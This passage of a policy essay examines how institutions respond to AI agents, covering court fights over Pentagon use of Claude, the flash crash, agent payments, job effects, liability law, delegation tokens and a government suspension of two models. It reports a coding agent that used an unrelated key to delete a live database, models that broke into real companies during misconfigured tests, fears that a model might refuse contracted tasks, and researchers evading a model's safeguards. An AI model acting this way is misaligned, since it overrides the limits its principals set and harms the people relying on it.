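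In Washington, a federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the second label. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges managing military technology during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On September 25 it upheld the label by two votes to one. In the majority's view, the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the contract allowed (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Lin had stressed that Anthropic had no access to a model once the military had installed it. Both points can be true, because Anthropic would still design the next version.

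The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, despite Anthropic's victory in California. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The company argues that the ruling exposes businesses to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026) wrote on November 20, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the court would probably agree because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

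The courts acted quickly, but they were deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and neither ruled on how much control a person must have over a weapon. Contracts are also a poor way to settle that question, because a company's terms bind only its own customers. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and the Pentagon can buy from them even if Anthropic wins every remaining appeal.

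## Agents in the economy, from automated trading to payments and paid work

Financial markets often move too fast for people to review each step. Software has done most of the trading in American shares since at least 2010. Regulators have had 16 years to respond to what went wrong with the early programs, although these were not AI agents.

### The flash crash of May 6, 2010

American share prices had been falling all day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager's program began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The crash then unfolded in five steps:

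1. High-frequency trading firms, whose computers buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, largely to one another.
2. The reselling raised the trading volume, which made the fund manager's program sell faster.
3. The futures fell about 3% in four minutes. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
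4. At 2:45:28, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the futures began to recover.
5. Many firms' systems had meanwhile stopped trading individual shares. With so few buyers and sellers left, some shares traded for a penny and others for $100,000.

The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, at its lowest. According to CNNMoney (2010), the fall briefly erased $1 trillion in market value. The episode lasted about 36 minutes, and prices regained most of the loss. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. The exchange had to build the five-second pause in advance because nobody could have decided to pause trading in time.

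Explaining the crash took much longer. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the futures market's records, concludes that high-frequency traders did not cause it, because they traded that day much as they had on the three days before. In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, American prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in London, with manipulating the same futures. He had placed thousands of orders that he planned to cancel. People still dispute how much he contributed to the crash.

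### Brakes in five weeks, a full record in 14 years

| Date | Response | Time since the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 18, 2010 | Preliminary official report | 12 days |
| June 10, 2010 | Circuit breakers for single stocks | 5 weeks |
| September 30, 2010 | Final official report | 21 weeks |
| November 3, 2010 | Rule requiring checks before orders reach the market | 26 weeks |
| May 31, 2012 | Price limits for single stocks and revised market-wide breakers | 2 years |
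| July 18, 2012 | Rule requiring a consolidated audit trail | 2 years |
| June 22, 2020 | Brokers begin reporting share orders to the audit trail | 10 years |
| May 31, 2024 | The audit trail's customer database opens | 14 years |

American exchanges already had market-wide circuit breakers, but they triggered only if the Dow fell at least 10%, so none halted trading on May 6, 2010. The SEC (2010), the US stock market regulator, then approved breakers for individual stocks. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved 10% or more within five minutes, every exchange had to pause trading in it for five minutes. The SEC approved this rule 16 weeks before the final official report, according to the dates in the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, the futures regulator. It could act before anyone had settled the cause because a pause is useful whatever the cause is. This is an important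 exception to the usual sequence of observing, interpreting and responding.

The rule on checks before trading took longer than the table suggests, because the SEC proposed it in January, more than three months before the crash, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2010). The rule made brokers run automatic tests for orders that looked mistaken or exceeded a set limit (SEC, 2010).

The audit trail was much harder to build. The SEC proposed it 20 days after the crash so that regulators could follow every quote and order across all markets, from the first instruction to the final trade. According to the SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017), the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body had to design the system jointly. They chose a contractor in January 2017 and replaced it two years later, according to SIFMA's *Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT)*. SIFMA represents securities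 firms and has fought over who pays for the system.

Even the finished audit trail can help investigate a crash but not stop one, because firms have until 8 a.m. on the next trading day to report. It also may not last in its present form. In a review this year, the SEC asked whether to replace it with a different system, according to the law firm Katten. On November 20 the SEC proposed to take control of it from the 29 exchanges and associations that govern it and to fund it through Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for comments, more than 16 years after the crash.

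### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The checks were already compulsory when Knight Capital, a large American broker, lost more than $460 million because of a software error on August 1, 2012. The SEC (2013) found that Knight had accidentally broken an unused function in its order-routing software in 2005 and left it there. In late July 2012, staff installed new code incorrectly, and some customer orders then triggered the old function. The router could no longer detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. In the first 45 minutes of trading, it sent more than four million orders while processing 212 customer orders.

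Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that identified an error in the router. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. The SEC also found that Knight had no adequate check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it, and that its financial controls could not stop the firm from exceeding its overall limits.

A circuit breaker limits how quickly a price can move, but it does not cap how much one firm can lose. The exchanges cancelled Knight's trades in only six stocks. The market recovered easily, but investors had to rescue Knight within days, and a rival took it over the following year.

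Knight's $12 million penalty came more than 14 months later and was trivial compared with the loss. The right rule was already in force, which weakens the idea that rules arrive too late. But the SEC had relied on firms to test their own controls, and it only learned that Knight's were inadequate after they failed.

Trading halts can also cause problems. On August 24, 2015, the new price limits halted trading nearly 1,300 times. Many exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, fell far below the value of their holdings, partly because traders couldn't price a fund when some of the shares it held had stopped trading.

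### When many agents sell at once

AI agents could make a crash more likely if many of them run on the same few models. Suppose 100 funds each have a 1% chance of selling $100 million of shares on any given day. If they decide independently, an average of one fund sells per day, and ten or more would sell on the same day about once in 50,000 years. If all 100 rely on the same model and it responds to the news in the same way for each of them, they will all sell on one day in 100, totaling $10 billion. Each fund sells equally often in both cases, and average daily selling is still $100 million, so a fund that looks only at its own record would notice no difference.

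Real funds would fall somewhere between these extremes, since they have different data, instructions and limits. Selling together also happened long before AI agents. People do it in a panic, and in August 2007 several hedge funds with similar computer models lost heavily within days as they sold the same shares. Shared AI models are a new way for this to happen, and it could spread widely because only a few companies make the strongest models.

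Sarah Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, asked in *Agents of change*, a June 30 speech to central bankers, whether markets need guardrails such as circuit breakers or kill switches. These would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find which features of an agent make it follow the herd. Neither the Bank of England nor American regulators appear to have since proposed a rule requiring such guardrails.

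The Bank's position had changed quickly. Computer Weekly reports that in January a committee of MPs accused it and Britain's financial conduct regulator of a "wait-and-see approach". Breeden (2026) rejected that description on April 1 in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. According to Seers (2026), the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient, but in June Breeden said they "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". She also thought it unrealistic to have a person approve everything agents do.

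A market-wide breaker is the easier of her two options because it stops everyone, so nobody has to find the faulty model first. A kill switch for that model would do less damage to other traders, but someone would have to know which orders came from it. The American audit trail must identify brokers, account holders and anyone with discretion over an account, but the SEC's summary of its requirements does not include the AI model behind an order. Switching off an agent halfway through a strategy could also leave its owner with half of a trade that was safe only when complete.

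Both tools work best on an exchange, but currency dealers trade in many places, and nobody can halt them all. In October 2016, the pound fell about 9% against the dollar within minutes during Asian trading hours, then regained much of the loss. Chicago's exchange paused its currency futures during the fall. The pause may have made matters worse because some dealers used those futures to set their own prices.

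The danger still lies mostly in the future. Breeden cites evidence that trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk tasks such as research. In a Cambridge survey, 52% of finance firms already used agentic AI, according to the trade publication Banking Exchange, but that figure would include a bank with one agent summarising documents.

### How an agent pays

Suppose someone asks an agent to keep her fridge stocked for up to $150 a week. A card purchase then has five stages:

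1. *Mandate.* She gives digital permission that sets the budget and perhaps the shops, like the "open" mandate in Google's payment standard.
2. *Order.* The agent chooses the groceries, and the shop returns a total.
3. *Authorisation.* The shop's bank sends a request through the card network to her bank, which checks for funds and signs of fraud and usually answers within seconds.
4. *Settlement.* The banks transfer the money, often a day or more later.
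5. *Dispute.* If something is wrong, she asks her bank to reverse the charge, and the shop can contest this.

If a customer's agent misreads a recipe and orders 30 litres of milk, the order may pass every check because it is within budget and comes from an approved shop. The shop delivers exactly what the agent ordered, so the customer's complaint fits none of the usual grounds for a card dispute, which are unauthorised purchases, goods that never arrived and goods that didn't match their description. Whether the customer, the shop or the agent's maker should pay is a question of liability.

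Card payments leave time to correct a mistake, but instant bank transfers usually reach the recipient within seconds and are hard to reverse. If shops steer agents towards instant transfers to avoid card fees, small errors will become harder to undo, even if agents don't make more of them.

### Where the law expects a click

European consumer law is written for people looking at a screen. Under a 2011 EU directive, a button that places an order must make clear that the customer must pay, with words such as "order with obligation to pay". Otherwise the order does not bind the customer. A customer whose agent orders directly through the shop's software does not see that warning.

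EU payment rules generally require a bank to check a customer's identity in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. For an online purchase, the customer's approval must be tied to a particular amount and payee. Someone who gives an agent a weekly budget doesn't know in advance how much each purchase will cost or who will be paid. The rules make exceptions for some payments the customer agreed to earlier, such as subscriptions, so banks may find a way to allow purchases by agents.

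American law has a similar difficulty. A 1978 statute limits customers' losses when someone takes money from their accounts without authority. But a customer who gives another person the means to pay is generally responsible for that person's payments until she tells the bank to stop them. Congress had in mind a relative with a bank card, and it isn't clear how the rule applies to software that misunderstood an instruction.

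Breeden says the unsettled issues include how users can safely consent to many purchases at once and how to stop each technology company from building its own closed payment system. The British Treasury plans to consult on adapting payment rules to agents. Few people let agents pay yet, so this response comes at an earlier stage of adoption than it did for motor cars or social media. Breeden said in June that consumers and merchants mainly used agents for recommendations, while people still completed the purchases.

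In December 2025, Visa reported that it and its partners had completed hundreds of purchases started by agents. Its network handles more than 200 billion payments a year. Visa predicted that millions of consumers would buy through agents by the 2026 holiday season, but it earns fees from such purchases, so the count is more informative than the forecast. Pilots by Visa and Mastercard show that agents can make payments but have not established customer demand.

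### More code, somewhat more software

There is better evidence on paid work, especially programming. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

A simple calculation shows how both figures can be right. If writing code is a share *s* of the work behind a release, and it becomes 2.8 times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

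output = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/2.8)

A 180% increase in coding speed would raise releases by 30% if coding took about 36% of the time needed for a release. On that assumption, even instant coding would raise releases by only about 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and approve it. The estimate is crude, since 180% is the top of the researchers' range. The limit would also rise if agents took over testing and review.

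*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is decent evidence that the extra code wasn't simply bad. But developers with a target for the number of changes can split their work into smaller changes, and the firm may keep a change because nobody uses it. The number of releases is probably a better measure of what customers gain.

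### A slow decline in call centres

Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) that employment in the industry was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots, but that is weak evidence that chatbots caused it, since companies also move calls to cheaper countries and push customers towards websites. The Philippine industry association, which promotes the industry, said its members added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both reports could be right if work is still moving to the Philippines while it shrinks elsewhere.

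A fall of 5.3% over nearly three years is about 2% a year. Call centres lose far more staff than that through ordinary resignations, so an employer can shrink by hiring fewer people, without announcing layoffs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay, and most of that loss would not show up in unemployment figures.

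### Can unemployment insurance and training adjust?

Unemployment insurance is one of the faster institutions. An American who loses a job can usually claim within days, and most states pay for up to 26 weeks. Nobody has to prove that AI was responsible or pass a new law, which avoids most of the observation and interpretation that slow other responses. But it generally pays nothing to a graduate whom nobody hires, or to a worker who takes a worse job. The Philippines, where call centres are a major employer, pays for at most two months.

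The pandemic tested the capacity of the American unemployment system. In March 2020, new unemployment claims rose from about 200,000 a week to more than six million within a month. Before the end of March, Congress added $600 a week to everyone's benefits. It chose a flat sum partly because many states' old computers couldn't calculate a percentage of each worker's wages. As a result, many people received more than they had earned at work. Others waited weeks for a first payment, mainly because the offices that had to carry out Congress's decision were slower than Congress had been in making it.

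A special programme for workers displaced by AI would probably help them more slowly than general insurance would. In 1962 the United States created one for people who lost their jobs because of imports, but they had to prove the connection, and no group of workers qualified until 1969. Proving that an agent took a job would be at least as hard, particularly when the employer just stopped hiring.

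Some American programmes that train people for particular local industries have raised earnings in randomised trials, so retraining can work. But colleges have to predict which skills employers will still want when a course ends. If METR's time horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold during a two-year course. Agents wouldn't necessarily take over the job the student was training for, but the college's forecast would be much less reliable. Shorter courses and support that workers keep when they move between jobs would help, because they depend less on accurate forecasts.

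### Does slow adoption give institutions time?

The figures for releases and call-centre jobs support the view that firms change much more slowly than AI models do. If most employers take years to reorganise, ordinary staff turnover can absorb part of the change, and governments can repair their benefit systems before they are needed. This argument is strongest for paid work, where few effects have looked sudden so far.

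AI agents are likely to spread faster in trading than in paid work, because a firm that already sends its orders by computer doesn't have to redesign anyone's job to let a new model choose them. Payments probably fall between the two, because shops and banks must connect their systems first. Once they have, millions of customers could start using agents after one app update.

Slow adoption also helps only if institutions use the time to prepare. The audit trail had a regulator in charge, a trillion-dollar warning and a clear purpose, yet it took 14 years to complete. Slow adoption may not last, either. The economists Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries* (2020) that nearly all the American losses in routine jobs since the 1980s came during recessions. If firms adopt agents in the same way, the largest job losses will come when unemployment offices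 are already busiest.

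## Who is responsible for what an agent does

The fourth premise of the pessimistic case is that nothing else closes the gap in time. Existing law might close part of the gap, because courts can apply it to agents without waiting for a legislature. A court needs to know which system acted, for whom, and with what permission, and technical records can help answer those questions. Who should pay for the harm is a legal question that the records can't help with.

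### A deleted folder

Suppose Ana, a wedding photographer, tells her AI agent to delete duplicate pictures from her online storage. Her agent hires an agent run by a company called Tidy for $40 and gives it access to everything Ana's account can reach, including a folder that Ben, another photographer, has shared with her. Tidy's agent mistakes Ben's pictures for duplicates and deletes them. Ben has no other copy and has to refund his clients $20,000.

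Tidy's agent did the deleting. It was working both for Ana, through her agent, and for Tidy, which earned the fee. Ana had permitted it to delete only her own duplicates, but the key allowed far more. Ben could try to recover his money from Ana, Tidy, the maker of Ana's agent or the developer of the model inside either agent.

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a real incident that began in a similar way. In April, a coding agent at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, had trouble with its login details while working in a test environment. It found a key to the company's cloud storage in an unrelated file and used it to delete the volume that held the live database.

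### Five kinds of law

Agency law makes a principal liable for some acts of her agent, a person or company that has agreed to act for her and under her control. The Restatement of Agency, a summary of American law that courts often follow, treats a computer program as a tool of whoever uses it, so neither program is legally Ana's agent. Tidy could be her agent, because it is a company. But Ana doesn't control how Tidy works, so a court would probably call it an independent contractor, and customers usually aren't liable for a contractor's carelessness.

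Agency law can be more useful against vendors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a federal court in 2024 let a job applicant argue that a seller of screening software had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court allowed older applicants to pursue an age discrimination claim together.

Under a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person reviews it. Ana therefore probably has a contract with Tidy, though she may never have heard of the company. Tidy's terms might limit its liability to the $40 fee. Ben never agreed to that limit, but he also has no contract with Tidy to enforce. If he recovered $20,000 from Ana, she might get only $40 back from Tidy.

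For a negligence claim, Ben has to show that someone owed him a duty of care, breached it and caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Foreseeability is easier to show than it seems because, as Blycha and colleagues explain, a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not exactly how it will happen. After incidents like the one at PocketOS, a company could hardly argue that nobody expects an agent to delete the wrong data. Monroy, in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, warns that jurors may even treat an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

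Ben may have more trouble with the type of loss, since many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, and it is unsettled whether deleted files count as damaged property. He also has to prove carelessness. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. Suppose Tidy's agent deletes the wrong data in one job in 10,000, at an average cost of $20,000:

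expected harm per job = $20,000 ÷ 10,000 = $2

If a confirmation step costs 50 cents per job and prevents 90% of these mistakes, it saves an average of $1.80 per job in losses, so Tidy was careless to leave it out. Even with the step, one job in 100,000 would still go wrong. Over a million jobs, ten people like Ben would lose a total of $200,000, perhaps without anyone having been careless. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework when reasonable care can't eliminate the risk.

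Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness, but Ben would have to show that a product was defective. One wrong deletion doesn't prove a defect, because even a well-designed agent will make some mistakes. American courts have often treated software as a service instead of a product. But in May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of the chatbot app Character.AI to proceed.

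The European Union's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026, expressly covers software. It also covers destroyed data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. It would therefore help a bride who lost her own wedding pictures but not Ben, who lost his working files.

Computer-crime law is the least suited to accidents. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), prohibits intentional access without authorisation, and a victim who sues usually has to show at least $5,000 in losses. Ben's losses were large enough, but he had given Ana access to the folder and nobody meant to damage it. The intent requirement is also an obstacle to charges over July's Hugging Face intrusion. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes another example, in which Anthropic's models broke into real companies during security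 tests. In some of the prompts, the models were told that their environment was simulated, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet. It seems right that such mistakes aren't automatically crimes, but the victims then need some other remedy.

### Recent rulings

The most important ruling on agents so far concerns Comet, a browser sold by the AI company Perplexity, with an assistant that can buy things for its user. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, but Perplexity kept sending it there without the line of text that would have identified it. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and barred the assistant from Amazon, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). She relied on an earlier case about a company that had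 kept entering Facebook with its users' consent after Facebook told it to stop.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed her on August 4. The judges held that the assistant is "a tool, not a person" and that the user was the one who accessed Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

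Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) says the decision may give AI developers some protection. That protection may be narrow. According to the part of the opinion quoted by ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), the assistant sent screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and received instructions on what to click. The requests to Amazon therefore came from the user's machine. If Tidy's agent runs on Tidy's servers, a court could decide that Tidy accessed Ben's folder. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at how much a provider does, though nobody yet knows how much is too much. The judges left open whether Perplexity could be liable for other harm, and whether Amazon could enforce its terms against users.

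Judges also disagree about whether a warning protects an AI company. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves. In May 2025 a court in Georgia had ruled for OpenAI over a false statement by ChatGPT about a radio host, partly because OpenAI warned users about errors. Both cases concern statements rather than actions, but the disagreement matters for agents too. Ben, for example, never saw any warning because he never used either agent.

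The Ninth Circuit took just under five months to correct Chesney's order, which is fast enough to be evidence against the fourth premise. But the ruling settled only one question under one statute, at a preliminary stage of the case. Courts are fairly good at rejecting the idea that the software is responsible. A Canadian tribunal did so in 2024, when Air Canada tried to blame its chatbot for wrong advice. Courts have made less progress on deciding which person or company is responsible.

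### The records a court would need

Ben can't use any of these laws well if the storage service's log shows only that Ana's account deleted 3,000 files. Four kinds of record would help:

- *An agent identifier* shows which software acted and which running copy of it. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that standards have not always distinguished the two. "Tidy's agent" is too vague if Tidy was running thousands of copies.
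- *Signed proof of authority* shows who gave the agent permission, for what and until when. A cryptographic signature makes later changes detectable.
- *An action log* connects the instruction to each step that followed. Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, observe that existing logs often capture isolated events without consistently showing who delegated the task or what the user intended.
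- *A revocation record* shows whether anyone had cancelled the permission, and when.

Tang and Saadé compare such records to software bills of materials, lists of components that help investigators trace a fault in ordinary software. Like Csernatoni and Pawlak, they want an agent to lose access if it starts acting oddly.

### How permission passes down a chain

Much of the web already handles permission with OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one service limited access to another without sharing her password. In an example from the IETF, a photo-sharing site lets a printing company print a user's private pictures by giving it a token, a digital pass that states what the company may do.

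Ana's storage service could use similar tokens, with each agent passing on less permission than it received:

| Holder | Permitted action | Folders | Expires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana's agent | Delete duplicates, or hire another agent to do it | All of Ana's own | Friday |
| Tidy's agent | Delete duplicates | Ana's 2025 weddings | 6 p.m. today |

Ana's agent would exchange its token for a narrower one that names both agents. Before deleting anything, the storage service would check that every signature is genuine, that no permission is wider than the one before it, and that none has expired or been revoked. The permission at the end of a chain of *n* links is whatever all of them allow:

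P = P₁ ∩ P₂ ∩ … ∩ Pₙ

Ben's folder is in neither row, so the service would refuse to delete it. That would be much better for Ben than winning a lawsuit. But the check can't establish whether two pictures in the right folder are really duplicates. Also, if the service looks for cancelled tokens only once an hour, Tidy's agent could continue for nearly an hour after Ana cancels.

Many companies instead give software a static key, which works for whoever holds it. API Evangelist notes that a leading IETF proposal calls this an antipattern for agent identity. A token that worked only for a named agent and task would have been of little use to the agent at PocketOS. But Reece (2026) points out in *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* that today's tokens were designed for a single trust domain and only a few steps of delegation. Ana's request may pass through several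 companies.

### Where the standards stand

An IETF working group has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), the proposal that criticises static keys. It describes how to combine existing standards and defines no new protocol. Its contributors work at companies including Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and Okta, which sells identity software. IDPro's *Assembly Required* sums up their view by calling the problem "an assembly gap" rather than a standards gap. If they are right, adoption could be fairly quick, because many companies already run most of the components.

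Other work at the IETF is less settled. The OAuth group spent September re-examining whether its old assumptions still hold for agents (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*). Two independent proposals for agent permissions share the name AAuth (Flanagan, 2026, *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*). In July the IETF declined a request for a session on agent audit trails (Kühlewind, 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*). It held one in November, but such a session usually comes before a working group exists.

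The US standards institute, NIST, started an AI agent standards initiative in February 2026. Its cybersecurity centre proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but courts and government buyers may treat it as a measure of reasonable care.

Two protocols already carry much of the traffic between agents and other software. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol connects agents to each other. Blycha and colleagues argue that such protocols can establish that an agent exists and has technical permission, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the permission was valid. For example, Ana's signature on a permission to delete Ben's pictures could be genuine even though she had no right to let anyone delete them.

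One proposal for filling the "legal attribution gap" is an *authority layer*. An independent registry would link every AI system to an identified person or company. That person or company could cancel the agent's authority at any time. Contract terms written partly in code would be attached to the agent, and software would check each act against those terms and the relevant law as it happened.

Linking permission to someone who can be sued is a sound idea. Checking each act against the law is much more ambitious, since even judges disagree about what is "reasonable". The paper lists empirical validation as an open question and participants outside the framework as a limitation. A registry that let one person enrol unlimited agents would repeat Moltbook's problem.

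### Who should pay

The least disruptive option is to let courts extend existing liability law case by case. This fits the position of Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who has refused to treat agents as independent actors, according to Brinsa. The main objection is that victims must pay for expensive lawsuits with uncertain results. Ben might spend more than $20,000 proving which company was careless, or find that none was. A state can bring a broader case, as California has against OpenAI, but that case uses public-nuisance law, which protects rights shared by a community and would do little for one photographer.

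Strict liability would make whoever deploys an agent pay for the harm it causes, even if they weren't careless. If Tidy took the precaution in the earlier calculation, compensating the remaining victims would add 20 cents to the cost of each job. Tidy could easily pass that on to its customers, and it would have a reason to look for better precautions. But deployers may be paying for faults in a model they can't inspect or repair. Tang and Saadé expect full responsibility to make deployers cautious, and Blycha and colleagues think strict liability could seriously impede the use of agents unless companies can manage and insure the risk. Treating Ana as the deployer would also be harsh, since she only asked for help with duplicates.

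Compulsory insurance would at least ensure there was money to pay claims if Tidy went bankrupt. Tang and Saadé report that insurers are struggling to price losses with no clear human culprit. Since January 2026, widely used American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The hardest problem is that many losses may occur at once. Ten wrong deletions in a million jobs cost $200,000, but a faulty update that spoiled one job in 100 would cost $200 million. Car insurers rarely face this problem because most crashes happen independently of one another.

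Some researchers would rather prevent the harm. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing agents to refuse seriously unlawful acts, even when their principals order them. This could work well for plain crimes such as breaking into a bank. But legality often depends on facts the agent doesn't know. Tidy's agent thought it was deleting duplicates for their owner, so a rule against unlawful acts wouldn't have stopped it.

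A last proposal is to give agents limited legal status, as companies have, so that they could own assets and victims could sue them directly. This wouldn't require believing that agents are conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, but the European Union never adopted it. The objection is that owners could use this status to escape liability. For example, if Tidy's agent owed Ben $20,000 but Tidy had given it only $100, Ben would be left $19,900 short.

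Strict liability for companies that sell agents' services, backed by insurance, seems best for cases like Ben's. Ordinary negligence rules would still be enough for individuals such as Ana. But courts are unlikely to impose strict liability broadly on their own, and they can't make insurance compulsory, so this solution would need new legislation, even though existing law was supposed to be sufficient.

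### Identification without exposure

All these proposals work better if someone can trace an agent to a person, but people could lose privacy if identification were compulsory. Flanagan gives the example of a woman who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits her medical condition and gets her to a job interview she is hiding from her employer. Her instruction reveals much more than a record of the websites visited would. If every agent carried a permanent identifier for its owner, companies could combine what they knew about her.

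Identification also gives websites more power to exclude agents they dislike. Amazon has security reasons for identifying agents, but it also earns money from advertisements that shopping agents ignore. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports that the institute and the American Civil Liberties Union urged the court to reject Amazon's broad reading of computer-crime law.

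As Flanagan notes, a service can verify that an agent has permission without learning who gave it. Tidy doesn't need Ana's name for a $40 cleaning job. Her agent could instead present a token showing that a trusted company knows who she is and that she has insurance. If something went wrong, a court could order that company to name her. The company would hold a list that hackers and governments might want, so it should keep as little information as possible.

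## How fast governments can act by statute, order, accord or treaty

Making companies strictly liable for their agents would need new legislation, which is usually slow, but governments can act faster in other ways. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of the world's most capable AI models within hours, although Congress could not agree on a national AI law that year.

| Instrument | Usual time | Legal force | Reversal | Who must agree |
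| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive order or directive | Hours to months | Binding if existing law gives the power | Very easy | The president or an agency |
| Voluntary accord | Weeks to months | Little or none | Any company can walk away | The government and each company |
| Statute | Months to years | Binding, and courts can enforce it | Usually needs another statute | A legislature and usually an executive |
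| International agreement | Months to decades | Binds only countries that accept it | Hard to amend, easier to leave | Every country that joins |

Orders are easy to reverse, which is useful when an order is a mistake but also means a good one may not last. In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

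### Eighteen days without Fable

On June 2, 2026, Trump ordered agencies to set up voluntary reviews of the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, as Rasser (2026) explains in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. Ten days later, his administration demanded a licence for two models already in use.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, which fewer customers could use (Greenberg Traurig, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around Fable's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary. About a day later, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department.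 According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees, and gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

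The department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Officials can send one without consulting the public. They have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

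The letter's legal basis is doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet covered foreigners from everywhere. Export law treats the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. But someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer, not the model's weights or code, and the department had previously classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

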